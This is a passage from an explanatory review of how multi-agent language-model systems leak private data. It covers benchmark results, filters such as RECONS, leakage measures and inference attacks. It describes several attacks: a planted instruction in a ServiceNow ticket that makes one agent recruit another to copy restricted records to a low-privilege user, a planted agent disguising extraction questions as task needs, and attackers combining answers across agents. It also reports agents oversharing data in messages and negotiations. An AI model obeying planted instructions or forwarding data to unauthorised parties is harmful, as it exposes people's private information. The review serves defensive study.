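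The 68.8% also depends on the strict definition of a leak. One unnecessary date of birth counts as much as an entire medical record, even if the company fully trusts the agent that receives it. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish sharing more than a task needs, which breaches data minimisation, from sharing data with an unauthorised party, and they mainly measure the first. They concede that a company may accept such oversharing if it trusts its agents and secures its logs. But if a company has specifically denied Baker access to the salaries, the same message would give data to an unauthorised party.

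The paper also has an unexplained gap between two of its results. In a smaller test without attacks, on four software frameworks for building agent systems, only 28% to 35% of message exchanges leaked data. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the main test to its attack scenarios, but its scenarios without attacks leaked at 69.3%, so attacks can't explain the gap. The main test is good evidence that messages leak more than final answers, but weaker evidence of how often messages leak in ordinary use.

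### Adding agents to the same job

AgentLeak's tests used only two agents. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios under each of six arrangements, tracking one forbidden value per scenario. Their main tests used Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, and the LangGraph framework. The ranges in the table cover runs without an attack and runs at each of two attack levels.

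| Arrangement | Number of agents | Runs in which an added agent received the value |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 2 | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 7 | 34.4–38.6% |
| Peers | 4, 7 or 10 | 43.1–47.8% |
| Hierarchy with two sub-coordinators | 7 | 49.9–52.2% |

The share of runs with any leak hardly changed with team size, staying between 60.6% and 62.8%. But in larger teams, the value reached agents that the smaller team didn't have. Without an attack, it reached an added agent about as often with four peers (45.6% of runs) as with ten (44.7%).

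The two-agent arrangement scores 0% by definition because it has no added agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram also treat every added agent as unauthorised, since they assigned new roles without extending anyone's permissions. A company that adds agents would presumably authorise some of them to see the data, making disclosures to those agents legitimate. The results are most relevant to an administrator who adds agents to an existing workflow without reviewing who should see what.

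The paper also reports that the value reached some unauthorised recipient in 84.3% to 86.0% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of about 62% for runs with any unauthorised disclosure. The comparison between arrangements still seems useful, but the overall rates may be unreliable.

How an agent phrased its request also mattered. In longer conversations where the type of each turn was scripted, agents disclosed the value in 25.9% of the turns in which one agent asked another to confirm or restate it, compared with less than 3% for every other type of turn. Charlie may be more likely to disclose Dana's salary if Baker asks "Is it 58,000?" than if Baker asks for more background.

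Disclosure rates varied widely between models. In the arrangements with added agents, GPT-5-mini disclosed the value to one of them in 57.1% to 65.8% of runs, compared with 21.4% to 23.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and 9.3% to 11.5% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. GPT-5-mini is newer than Llama 3.3, so newer models don't necessarily disclose less. Gemini-3.7-Flash, the newest of the three, rarely forwarded identifiers such as account numbers in the hierarchy, but it passed on criminal histories in 63.6% of cases. An administrator who tested it only with account numbers would underestimate how often it passes on restricted data.

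### A 150-fold difference between frameworks

Ogundoyin and Ikram also ran the 485 scenarios on eight frameworks with the same model, prompts and tools. The leak rate was 43.38% with AutoGen and between 21% and 26% with LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI. It was 0.29% with Google ADK and below 0.7% with Semantic Kernel, LlamaIndex and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The gap between these two groups persisted when the researchers repeated the test with more randomness in the output.

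These rates appear to be shares of individual recorded events, such as messages and tool calls, so they aren't comparable with the shares of runs given above. Ogundoyin and Ikram didn't test what caused the gap. Each framework coordinated the agents differently, for instance through group chats or formal handoffs, which may have changed how much they told each other. A low leak rate alone is a poor reason to choose a framework, because it can also mean that the agents passed on wrong values. Of the values the researchers could check, such as phone numbers, 87% were correct with AutoGen but only 26% with LangGraph.

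They looked more closely at the difference between AutoGen and LangGraph in the seven-agent hierarchy. They identified the agent that first accessed the value and counted the steps from that agent to the nearest added agent.

| Distance to the nearest added agent | AutoGen | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| Two or more steps | 2.8% | 60.3% |

AutoGen's agents exchange messages, so every agent in the chain has to repeat the value. The low rate over longer distances suggests that they often left it out. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, so the value can arrive without anyone repeating it. The protection graph would show a possible transfer through both AutoGen's chain of agents and LangGraph's shared store, but the transfer happened far more often through the store.

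Ogundoyin and Ikram consider this explanation consistent with their records but not proven. It can't account for the 150-fold gap, because both frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, are in the group with high leak rates. The two tests also rank the frameworks differently. AutoGen leaked in more of the recorded events, but LangGraph more often delivered the value to added agents in the hierarchy.

### Agents that probe and agents that bargain

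In these tests, agents mostly disclosed data while trying to finish a shared job. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead planted an agent that tried to extract data from its teammates. The paper's test, MAMA, gave a synthetic private document to one agent in a team of four to six. The whole team then worked on a question that didn't require the document, such as the purpose of the unique identifier on an adoption certificate.

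Liu and colleagues first told the planted agent openly to steal personal data, but models often refused, so they had it present its questions as necessary for the task. The researchers let the agents talk for up to ten rounds and measured the share of private details that the planted agent recovered.

The planted agent recovered far fewer details when it was farther from the agent with the document. With Llama 3.1 70B and six agents in a chain, it recovered 21.8% of the details when the two were adjacent and 1.3% when they were at opposite ends. When all six agents could see each other's responses, it recovered 25.3% on average. Most of the leaking happened in the first two or three rounds, so ending a conversation early may not help much. Dates and places leaked more readily than names, and identifiers such as social security numbers hardly leaked.

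DeepSeek V3.1 followed a similar pattern, with lower rates in most arrangements. GPT-4o leaked only about 1% to 5%, and GPT-4o-mini about 3% to 8%, so the differences between arrangements were often too small and inconsistent to mean much.

Liu and colleagues recommend giving agents few connections and favouring chains or hierarchies. Ogundoyin and Ikram's results suggest that this advice has limits, since the hierarchy had the highest rate of disclosure to added agents on LangGraph. Keeping agents far apart in the network offers little protection if they can all read the same state.

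Agents may also disclose data because it helps them reach an agreement. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) simulated 200 negotiations between three to seven agents representing different parties. In one example, power companies, an environmental group and a public official negotiate over adding renewable energy to a grid. The official's agent privately tells one power company's agent that a large project is coming, which reveals why the official needs a quick deal. No agent is a planted attacker, but each has its own interests and may exploit what it learns.

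The table shows the share of private facts that the agents disclosed at least partly.

| Model | Without being told which facts were private | With instructions not to disclose them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate despite explicit instructions, but the detailed results give 25.0%.)

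Explicit instructions helped only a little. Most disclosures were hints rather than complete statements, and with instructions, GPT-5 fully disclosed only 5.0% of the private facts. Apart from GPT-4, these models are newer than AgentLeak's, but they have also been replaced by newer ones.

It is harder to say how many of these disclosures were mistakes. *PiSAs* (2026), which introduces another benchmark for multi-user systems, notes that MAGPIE attaches a penalty to each private fact instead of judging who may receive it. Under contextual integrity, it may be acceptable to tell one ally about a deadline but not the whole group. MAGPIE's negotiations also become solvable once the agents reveal the private facts, so a person in the same position might choose to reveal some of them.

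### When someone plants the request

An agent may disclose data because it misjudges what another agent needs or because someone has induced it to. AgentLeak tested both situations. Messages between its agents leaked data in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with weak attacks and 66.3% with strong ones, so attacks made little difference to how often agents overshared with each other. But an attacker can also direct the data to someone who wants to misuse them.

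The Hacker News (2025) reported such a case in November 2025, involving ServiceNow, whose software companies use to manage support tickets and other records. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had tested its Now Assist agents. By default, these agents can find others on their team and ask them for help. The test worked as follows:

1. A user with few rights created a ticket and put an instruction for AI agents in it. This user couldn't open other people's tickets.
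2. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket.
3. The agent read the planted instruction and, through ServiceNow's software, recruited a more powerful agent to carry it out.
4. The second agent read a restricted ticket and copied its contents into the first user's ticket, where that user could read them.

Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, so the software allowed both the read and the write. This is a confused deputy problem in which the misled agent enlists a second agent. On a protection graph, the pass rule covers the last step, because one agent reads the restricted ticket and writes to a ticket that the user can open. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

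ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the company also emailed customers about the risks but left the feature on by default. Costello thinks customers should have to switch it on themselves. That seems better, since AppOmni says administrators often don't realise their agents are on the same team.

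The test shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed or that anyone used it against a customer. MIT's AI Agent Index lists it as risk research rather than an incident. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, but its other recommendations don't require that product. They include separating agents into small teams by task and having a person approve actions by powerful tools.

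Human approval can stop a planted instruction if the reviewer notices that categorising tickets doesn't involve copying one into another. It works less well for spontaneous disclosures, which may be a few unnecessary words in one of hundreds of ordinary messages.

### Filtering messages by recipient

Telling agents to respect privacy only partly prevents leaks. In a separate set of AgentLeak scenarios without attacks, a prompt with this instruction reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in messages and memory only from 31% to 29%. A filter on final answers almost eliminated leaks there but had no effect on messages, because it didn't check them.

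Filtering the messages themselves worked much better. In a test on 120 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues removed unnecessary fields from messages and shared memory, which reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In 50 other scenarios, strict settings stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data, and the agents completed only 35% to 65% of tasks. Agents often need some sensitive data to do their work, so a useful filter has to let that data through.

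Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, RECONS, tries to do this by considering who will receive each value. It has three stages:

1. Detection: pattern matching and language models look for sensitive values in what an agent is about to send or store.
2. Decision: the filter checks whether the recipient may have each value it found.
3. Transformation: if the recipient may not have the value, the filter disguises or removes it. For example, it can replace an account number with an encrypted one in a similar format, or a name with a pseudonym.

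The researchers compared RECONS with Presidio, a standard tool for removing personal data, and with blanket redaction, which removes every sensitive value it detects. They also tested a version of RECONS that used one fixed list of permitted fields for all recipients. The table shows the results on 405 scenarios they hadn't used to develop the filter.

| Filter | Forbidden disclosures that remained | Permitted disclosures kept |
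|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Fixed list of permitted fields | 29.81% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS stopped nearly as many forbidden disclosures as blanket redaction and kept far more of the permitted ones. But the fixed list stopped almost as many forbidden disclosures and kept every permitted one, so most of the advantage over blanket redaction didn't come from checking the recipient. The figures for permitted disclosures also rest on only 303 cases, and the difference between RECONS and blanket redaction comes from 10 of the 405 scenarios. The paper doesn't explain the 0.0% for no filter, which is puzzling because a system without a filter doesn't remove anything.

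Checking the recipient did have a clear effect in an earlier test of the decision stage. The fixed list allowed 50 of 2,092 forbidden disclosures, while RECONS allowed none. All 50 involved fields that some agents were allowed to receive but the added agent was not. RECONS would probably have a greater advantage in a company where access to many fields differs between agents, as access to salaries does between Charlie and Baker.

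Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried a stricter rule, which blocked a value if the recipient had any path to an unauthorised agent. It blocked 14 of 17 permitted disclosures, because having a path doesn't mean the recipient will pass the value on. The protection graph's caution is useful for reviewing permissions, but makes it a poor filter for individual messages.

RECONS let through 10,116 forbidden disclosures. Most of these (9,657, or 95.5%) contained values that the detection stage had missed, so the later stages never considered whether the recipient should get them. Another 452 were in places such as logs and tool requests, where the filter couldn't identify a recipient and used general rules for each field instead.

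Sensitive values are hardest to detect when their format doesn't show that they are sensitive. RECONS missed or failed to remove 23.3% of forbidden values with a recognisable format, such as account numbers, but 55.7% of those sensitive because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy. A filter can find "58,000" in Charlie's message fairly easily, but it is more likely to miss the raise if Charlie writes that Dana "will finally catch up with the rest of her team".

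## How does a summary differ from a copy?

Charlie's written remark that Dana "will finally catch up with the rest of her team" is a very short summary of part of the payroll file. It contains no figures from the file, but Baker can still learn from it that Dana is getting a raise and that her colleagues currently earn more.

A summary is the result of a process that takes a source and discards some of it. If X is the source, the summary is S = f(X), where f can give the same result for different sources. Charlie could have written the same remark if Dana's new salary were 57,000, so nobody can recover the exact figure from the remark alone. A complete copy has no such ambiguity. (When a language model writes the summary, the result also depends on random choices during generation, so one source can lead to several summaries.)

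How much a summary leaves out is a poor guide to whether it is safe to share. Suppose a clinic has a ten-page record of a patient, and the agent that books appointments is not allowed to learn the diagnosis. A nine-page summary that leaves out only the diagnosis could be safe, while the summary "The patient has epilepsy" leaves out almost the whole record but reveals the diagnosis.

Whoever writes the summary decides what to discard. A language model generally favors what is important, which in a medical record is often the diagnosis. A summary that is good by ordinary standards is therefore likely to contain the restricted part, unless the model is told who will read it and what that reader isn't allowed to learn. A researcher might be allowed to study diagnoses but not to know whose they are, so a summary for the researcher should leave out the name. The booking agent already has the name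 and needs a summary without the diagnosis.

### Measuring what a summary reveals

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among N equally likely possibilities has log₂ N bits. If D is the restricted part of the source, the mutual information between D and the summary is the average amount by which the summary reduces uncertainty about D:

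`I(D; S) = H(D) − H(D | S)`

H(D) is the uncertainty before anyone reads the summary, and H(D | S) is the average uncertainty that remains after. Suppose Dana's salary is equally likely to be in any of eight bands, which is three bits of uncertainty. If a summary shows whether the salary is in the top four bands, two bits remain, so the mutual information is one bit.

Min-entropy leakage measures how much a summary improves the best single guess:

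`L = log₂ ( V(D | S) / V(D) )`

V(D) is the chance that the best guess without the summary is right, and V(D | S) is the average chance with it. In Dana's case the chance doubles from 1/8 to 1/4, so the leakage is again one bit.

The two measures can also differ greatly. The table compares two ways an agent might reveal a six-digit code, assuming all 1,000,000 codes are equally likely.

| What the agent reveals | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the code | Min-entropy leakage |
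|---|---|---|---|
| Always, which quarter of the range the code is in | 2 bits | 1 in 250,000 | 2 bits |
| The whole code one time in ten, otherwise nothing | About 2 bits | About 1 in 10 | About 16.6 bits |

Min-entropy leakage is more useful for a door code, because one correct guess opens the door. It also suits language models, which may usually follow an instruction to omit something but occasionally repeat it in full. An average over all their summaries would understate how serious these failures are.

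Calculating either measure requires probabilities that nobody has for ordinary prose. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) notes that mutual information is hard to measure reliably on text because the same content can take so many forms. Instead, researchers usually have a person or a model try to find the restricted fact, and count the successes. This gives a lower bound on what the text reveals, since a better reader might find more.

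One result holds even without exact figures. Suppose Baker uses Charlie's summary S, and nothing else that depends on the source X, to produce a new text Z. Then:

`I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; S)`

This is the data-processing inequality. It means that nothing computed from a summary alone contains more information about the source than the summary does. The inequality also holds with D in place of X, and for min-entropy leakage. If Charlie's summary contains no information about the diagnosis, no later agent, however capable, can extract the diagnosis from it. A capable agent might infer the diagnosis from a drug in the summary that treats only one disease, but then the summary did contain information about the diagnosis, even if a less capable reader missed it.

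Baker may be able to learn more than the summary alone contains by combining it with facts from elsewhere. Baker can also ask Charlie a follow-up question, and because Charlie still has the source, the answer may contain information that the summary didn't.

### Twenty harmless answers

Suppose Charlie won't reveal a six-digit code but will answer yes-or-no questions about it. Baker asks whether the code is 500,000 or higher, then whether it is in the upper half of the remaining range, and so on. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases, which is more than the 1,000,000 possible codes, so Baker will always find the code within twenty questions. Nineteen answers can distinguish only 524,288 cases, too few to guarantee finding it.

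Charlie needs to limit the total number of bits disclosed as well as the number per answer, because a rule that only limits each answer to one bit would permit every question in the series. Each answer seems harmless on its own, since Baker still has 500,000 codes to choose from after the first.

The limit has to cover all questions about the secret, across every conversation and agent, because otherwise ten agents could ask two questions each and pool the answers. It also has to be low enough that the secret stays hard to guess. Ten answers leave about 977 possible codes, which is little protection if the lock allows unlimited tries.

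A designer can limit the total by restricting the form of the answers. An answer with k possible forms reveals at most log₂ k bits by either measure. If Charlie may answer a scheduling request only with "morning", "afternoon", "either" or "neither", each reply reveals at most two bits. A refusal counts as a form too, so if Charlie refuses a yes-or-no question only for certain codes, each reply has three possible forms and can reveal up to 1.58 bits.

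This kind of limit is useless for an ordinary summary, because free text can take so many forms. A total limit is also inconvenient, because legitimate questions count toward it too, and Charlie eventually has to refuse one.

### Details that survive an instruction to omit them

A common safeguard is to tell the model what to leave out. In *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024) tested this on medical and legal documents to which they had added invented personal details. For comparison, two doctors wrote private summaries of 74 of the medical records.

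The doctors' summaries revealed no names, dates or locations, but they revealed gender through pronouns in 4.0% of cases. Gender was revealed in 8.0% of cases with GPT-4o, 16.3% with DeepSeek-Chat and 26.4% with Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o also kept 12.4% of locations. Having the model write a summary and then remove personal details from it worked well, but adding examples of private summaries to the prompt increased leaks from the two commercial models.

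These results show how well a summary hides the patient's identity. Hughes and colleagues wanted the summaries to keep the medical content, so even a summary with a perfect score could reveal a diagnosis that a clinic needs to hide from its booking agent.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) measured both kinds of detail using Clio, Anthropic's system for finding patterns in how people use its assistant. In Clio's first step, a small model, instructed to exclude identifying information, writes a short description of each chat. Annamalai and colleagues ran this step on 100 synthetic medical chats. The table shows the percentage of chats whose description still contained each detail.

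| Model | Age | Gender | Symptoms | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 22 | 53 | 27 | 49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2 | 53 | 42 | 39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 57 | 51 | 51 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 44 | 63 | 92 | 73 |

A disease doesn't identify anyone by itself, so a model could keep it without clearly disobeying the instruction. Clio also groups these descriptions and summarises them again before anyone sees the output. All four models are small, and larger or newer ones may do better. But small models are a natural choice for summarising millions of messages, so the results are relevant to anyone who plans to filter agents' messages at low cost.

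Removing identifiers from an existing text has a similar limitation. Xin and colleagues took patient profiles from medical exam questions and removed the identifiers with a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure. They gave a search program three reworded facts about each patient, had it pick the closest profile, and compared that profile with the original. 74% of the original information could still be inferred. Much of this was presumably clinical detail that the tool was never meant to remove, but it reveals facts about a particular person once someone can match the profile to them.

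### Finding a secret in other words

A filter that searches for "58,000" will miss "fifty-eight thousand", "just under 60k" and "the same as Priya". In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked them for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, so a filter searching for it would have found nothing. But when the secret was "violin", one model described a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

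A second copy of the model then saw two stories and had to choose the one written with a given secret word. Random guessing would be right half the time. Llama 4 Maverick chose correctly in 79.3% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.1%. Llama's improvement over chance is a min-entropy leakage of about two-thirds of a bit. A better reader can extract more. DeepSeek V3.2 identified 77.6% of its own stories, but Opus identified 86.7% of DeepSeek's.

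When told to avoid every theme associated with the word, the models still leaked it, but in a different way. They wrote about conspicuously different things, and GPT-5.4 then chose the right story out of two only 8.8% of the time. Anyone who knew this could pick the story GPT-5.4 rejected and be right 91.2% of the time.

Summaries give a model less freedom than stories do, and the results suggest that less freedom reduces leaks. Short jokes leaked nothing, and among the five-paragraph essays only Llama's clearly leaked. The experiment is still good evidence that a text can't be assumed free of the information just because it doesn't contain a particular word.

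To catch restatements, researchers use a semantic judge, a language model that scores how closely a message matches the meaning of a restricted fact. A message counts as a leak if its score reaches a threshold. For their AgentLeak benchmark, El Yagoubi and colleagues compared the semantic judge with simpler methods on 1,000 pieces of text.

| Method | Leaks found | False alarms on clean text |
|---|---|---|
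| Exact search for planted markers | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Exact search and known formats, such as card numbers | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Semantic judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

(One of the false-alarm rates is probably wrong. Adding detectors shouldn't reduce false alarms if any detector can raise one, and elsewhere the paper gives 4.8% for the judge alone.)

The judge was calibrated by comparing thresholds on 200 pieces of text that a specialist had labeled by hand. At 0.60, the judge missed 2.8% of leaks but raised false alarms on 12.4% of clean text. At 0.85, it raised false alarms on only 1.2% but missed 21.3% of leaks. The chosen threshold, 0.72, kept false alarms below 5%.

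That is accurate enough for comparing models in a benchmark, but less satisfactory for monitoring a company's messages. Judging from the reported figures, about half of the test material contained leaks. If only 100 of 10,000 real messages contained leaks, the system would find 93 of them and raise about 475 false alarms, at the rates for all three methods combined. Roughly five in six alerts would then be wrong.

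A threshold also may not suit other data or another judge. Ogundoyin and Ikram adapted the method for their own tests, with a different model as judge, and labelled 299 cases, of which 32 were leaks. AgentLeak's threshold of 0.72 missed six of the leaks. Lowering it to 0.50 missed two and added no false alarms. These numbers are rough because there were so few leaks, but the check takes little effort and is worth repeating whenever the judge or the kind of text changes.

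Researchers must also define what counts as a leak. The benchmark *PrivacyPeek* (2026) counts an item as disclosed only if the person and the sensitive fact appear together, so "someone in accounts is getting a raise" would not count. This rule makes scoring more consistent, but if Baker booked only one pay review in accounts that week, Baker could work out who is getting the raise.

The model that audits summaries for privacy may also miss what the model that wrote them missed. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested Clio's prompts on people's names that a model could mistake for something else. Some names got into the summaries, and the auditing model often missed them.

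### Restating classified information

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, a United States official who paraphrases or restates classified information must mark the new document to match the source, even though the wording is new. This is called derivative classification, and the official doesn't need the authority to classify information in the first place. The rule doesn't depend on detecting summaries, because the person who writes one has to mark it.

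The harm from a disclosure usually depends on the information, not its wording, and the person writing a summary may not know why the source is secret. A harmless-looking date, for instance, might show which informant supplied a report. The rule that a summary keeps its source's restrictions therefore leaves the decision to release information with officials who have the authority to make it. Under this rule, a writer who is unsure will tend to restrict too much rather than too little.

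The drawback is that harmless sentences can inherit a secret marking, and then people who need them can't read them. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 criticised excessive classification for making it harder for agencies to share information, and Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010. The executive order limits the problem by requiring authors to mark each portion of a document, usually each paragraph. An official who uses only an unclassified paragraph of a secret report doesn't have to classify the result.

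Under a strict version of the rule, everything Charlie writes with the payroll in its context inherits the payroll's restrictions, so Baker can't read even "Please book an hour with Dana on Tuesday". Marking portions helps less here, because it is hard to tell which parts of its context a language model used. A sensible compromise would be to restrict Charlie's free text by default but let it send Baker a fixed form with a name, a date and a duration. The form can't hold an explanation of the raise, and a program can check each field.

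### Confidential mail in Copilot's summaries

In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed that its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, had been summarising emails labelled confidential. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reported that these labels should have kept the messages out of Copilot. In an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The company identified the fault on 21 January and began rolling out a fix in early February.

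The fault apparently didn't show anyone another person's mailbox. Microsoft said that users gained no access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to a BBC report relayed in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026). NHS England, where a notice about the fault had appeared on an IT support dashboard, told the BBC that only the authors could access the drafts and sent emails that Copilot had processed, and that no patient data had been exposed.

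This makes the case much less serious than Baker reading the salaries, but the policy still failed. Microsoft's design excludes protected content from Copilot's answers even if the user is allowed to read it, so permission to read an email didn't include permission to have Copilot summarise it. One reason for such a rule is that a user can easily paste a summary into a document that has no label. The summary might also contain other people's words, since a sent reply often includes the messages it answers.

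## Can an agent infer restricted data that no one gave it?

Suppose Baker has permission to read a monthly report with the size and average pay of each team. In October, one team has five people and an average salary of 60,000. Then Tom leaves, and the November report gives an average of 57,500 for the other four. Baker can work out what Tom earned:

`5 × 60,000 − 4 × 57,500 = 300,000 − 230,000 = 70,000`

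Baker inferred Tom's salary from data it had permission to read. Neither report contained the salary, and nobody copied, summarised or described it for Baker.

An inference can be wrong even if the data behind it are correct. If one of the other four got a raise of 2,000 in November, Tom actually earned 72,000. An inference may also give only a range. If the report rounds averages to the nearest 500, Tom's salary could be anywhere from 67,750 to 72,250.

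A protection graph doesn't help much with inference. It shows a path from File 3 to Baker because a service reads the salaries and writes the report. But it would show the same path if the report gave only one average for the whole company, which reveals almost nothing about Tom. Other inferences involve no path. If the company publishes its pay scale and the staff directory lists everyone's grade, Baker can work out Dana's salary even if nobody has opened File 3 for years.

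### When does a correct inference count as knowing?

If the averages are exact and the other salaries stayed the same, Baker can reliably derive Tom's salary and therefore knows it by the earlier definition. Most inferences are less certain.

For these, it matters what Baker could have guessed beforehand. If nine in ten people in Dana's grade earn 58,000, Baker can guess that figure for each of them and be right 90% of the time without learning anything about any individual. Min-entropy leakage, the measure used above for summaries, accounts for this. Language models also have priors about people, which are assumptions they start with before they have any evidence. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how models infer demographic traits from the questions people ask, found that models made such inferences at a stable rate across runs, and it attributes the inferences to these priors.

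The test suggested earlier for the door code can show whether an agent derives Tom's salary from the evidence or answers with what it expects. If his salary were 66,000, the October average would be 59,200, and an agent that derives his pay would answer 66,000.

An agent's confidence matters too, because an agent that is right 60% of the time is far more useful to someone seeking restricted data if it can tell which of its guesses are right. Models can't always do this. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that six frontier models misjudged authors' ages and that their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The study used only three texts, so it is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

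How reliable an inference must be to do harm depends on what someone might do with it. A 60% chance of guessing a door code is enough to help a burglar. A rule that protects only true information would not cover false inferences, which can also do harm, for instance if an agent wrongly tells a manager that Dana is looking for another job.

### Trackers and compilations

Database researchers studied the same problem in the 1970s. Statistical databases gave totals and averages but not individual records, and many designers thought refusing questions about very small groups was enough protection. In 1979, Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that people could almost always get around such refusals with a "tracker", an extra group that they combine with the one they want to know about.

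Suppose a company has 100 employees, and its database gives total pay only for groups of 5 to 95 people. Dana is the only lawyer. Baker uses women, of whom there are 45 including Dana, as the tracker and asks for four totals:

1. Everyone who is a woman or a lawyer.
2. Everyone who is not a woman, plus any lawyers.
3. All women.
4. Everyone who is not a woman.

The first two totals together count Dana twice and everyone else once, while the last two count everyone once. Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves Dana's salary, although every question covered at least 45 people. In Tom's case, Baker didn't have to choose the groups, because Tom's departure created the second one.

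Researchers distinguish inference from aggregation, in which a collection is more sensitive than any single item in it. One phone number at an intelligence agency may be harmless, but the complete directory shows how large the agency is and how it is organised. Executive Order 13526, the American order on classified information, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a relationship that needs protection and that the individual items don't reveal.

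A company could apply the same rule to the two reports by letting Baker read either one but not both. The system would then have to track what Baker had read, including anything Baker got through other agents. Someone would also have to notice that the two reports were sensitive in combination, which is harder with thousands of documents than with two.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agent systems, uses "inference" more narrowly, for a deduction from a single response, and calls one that needs two or more responses "composition". According to the survey, controls that check one step at a time are least effective against composition. This makes sense, since a check on the November report alone would find nothing wrong.

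### Facts split among agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether agents can stop someone from combining their answers. They built 119 scenarios in which each defending agent held a table of harmless-looking facts. In one example, the first agent's table matches customer numbers to names, the second's lists what each customer bought, and the third's contains insurance claims. Together, the tables show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought devices to monitor his heart.

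An attacking agent questioned the defenders one at a time, and each could answer or refuse. The target was sensitive in some scenarios and harmless in others, but reaching it always required facts from several agents. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for reaching the target, so that its success wouldn't depend on working out a plan itself.

They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two defences. In the "theory-of-mind" defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and might be trying to find out. In the "collaborative consensus" defence, the agents share their records of past questions and answers and vote on whether to answer each new question, and a single vote against blocks the answer. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed completely, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios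 that succeeded.

| Defending model | Step-by-step reasoning | Theory of mind | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1 / 68.9 | 88.8 / 57.1 | 86.5 / 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1 / 65.9 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 89.9 / 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 / 63.6 | 94.2 / 61.6 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

(The abstract gives about 39% for step-by-step reasoning alone. In the detailed results, 39.1% is Gemini's rate when it also had a list of sensitive combinations and a record of earlier questions.)

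With Qwen and Gemini, ordinary reasoning seems to have provided no protection. Qwen's attacker learned something in 68.9% of sensitive scenarios, and the same share of harmless scenarios succeeded. Gemini's two figures also match. Many of the "blocked" attacks may therefore have failed because of ordinary mistakes unrelated to privacy.

Theory of mind blocked most attacks but lowered the success rate on harmless tasks by 12 to 13 percentage points for Qwen and Gemini, and by only 2 points for GPT-5. With consensus, harmless tasks succeeded slightly more often than with ordinary reasoning. But when the researchers paired each sensitive scenario with its harmless counterpart, consensus got both right in only 53% to 62% of pairs.

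Both defences also depended on a list of sensitive combinations, which a real company would have to write itself. For GPT-5, that list and a record of earlier questions blocked 92.1% of attacks without either defence. Consensus also brings together, in the shared record, the answers that the agents are trying to keep apart, so any defender that can read the record could make the inference itself.

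Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for similar reconstructions in the team conversations they had used to study how data spread. They tested whether the combined views of two agents would reveal the forbidden value when neither agent had it. They confirmed no reconstructions in 172,949 pairs. A model acting as judge had flagged 503 pairs, but on inspection 443 contained no evidence of the true value, and in the other 60 one agent already had it word for word. Two smaller tests, one on single channels and one on pairs of channels, also found none.

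The results are compatible. Patil and colleagues built secrets that could be recovered and told the attacker how to do it, whereas Ogundoyin and Ikram used scenarios that weren't designed for reconstruction, and many of their forbidden values, such as account numbers, can't be worked out from other facts. Their test was also narrower than it looks from the number of pairs, because all the pairs came from 485 scenarios. Checking the flagged pairs by hand removes false alarms but can't find reconstructions that the judge missed. Ogundoyin and Ikram acknowledge that a more capable attacker might succeed.

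The researchers also tested whether an agent's behaviour, such as its pattern of tool calls, reveals a value that the agent never mentions. After five turns, a classifier could tell apart two runs that differed only in that value with 56.6% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. This advantage over chance had disappeared after twenty turns, and it could have arisen because the researchers always generated the two runs in the same order.

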